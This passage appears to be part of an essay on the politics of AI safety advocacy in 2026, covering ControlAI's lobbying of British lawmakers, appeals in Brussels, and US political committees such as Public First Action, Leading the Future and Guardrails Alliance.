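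Britain is a clearer example of what experts can't do alone. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, briefed more than 150 lawmakers there in little over a year. Alfour (2026) reported in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that 112 of them supported its campaign for binding regulation. Ministers still refused to legislate. Da Rui and Fournes had a similar experience in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They argue that a movement would make it safer for such politicians to act. A movement might not have been enough in Britain, where ministers feared losing access to American models.

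American groups have begun to pressure candidates directly. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a nonprofit tied to separate political committees for Democrats and Republicans. Anthropic gave a quarter of the money, so the nonprofit's opponents can easily call this an industry campaign too. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that donors have given far too little to groups that organize ordinary people.

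In October, the progressive group Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). This threat is close to what Leicht thinks politicians need to hear, since he argues that a movement is useful only if it can credibly reward support for a particular policy.

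It isn't clear that anyone can carry out such a threat yet. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier law, lost a June congressional primary that centered on AI safety. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found only two potential Democratic presidential candidates, Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who supported even a pause on data centers. About half of the others did not reply.

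Pressure from inside the industry has had a more visible effect. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew $25 million from the industry's main political committee, Leading the Future, after technology workers objected. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) credits a committee called Guardrails Alliance with helping to rally those workers. On the day Guardrails Action's letter became public, Guardrails Alliance announced it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat. Leading the Future, which had raised more than $140 million, had supported all three.

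Guardrails Alliance chose these candidates from those the industry had supported. A politician could avoid becoming a target by refusing that support, even without voting for a testing rule.
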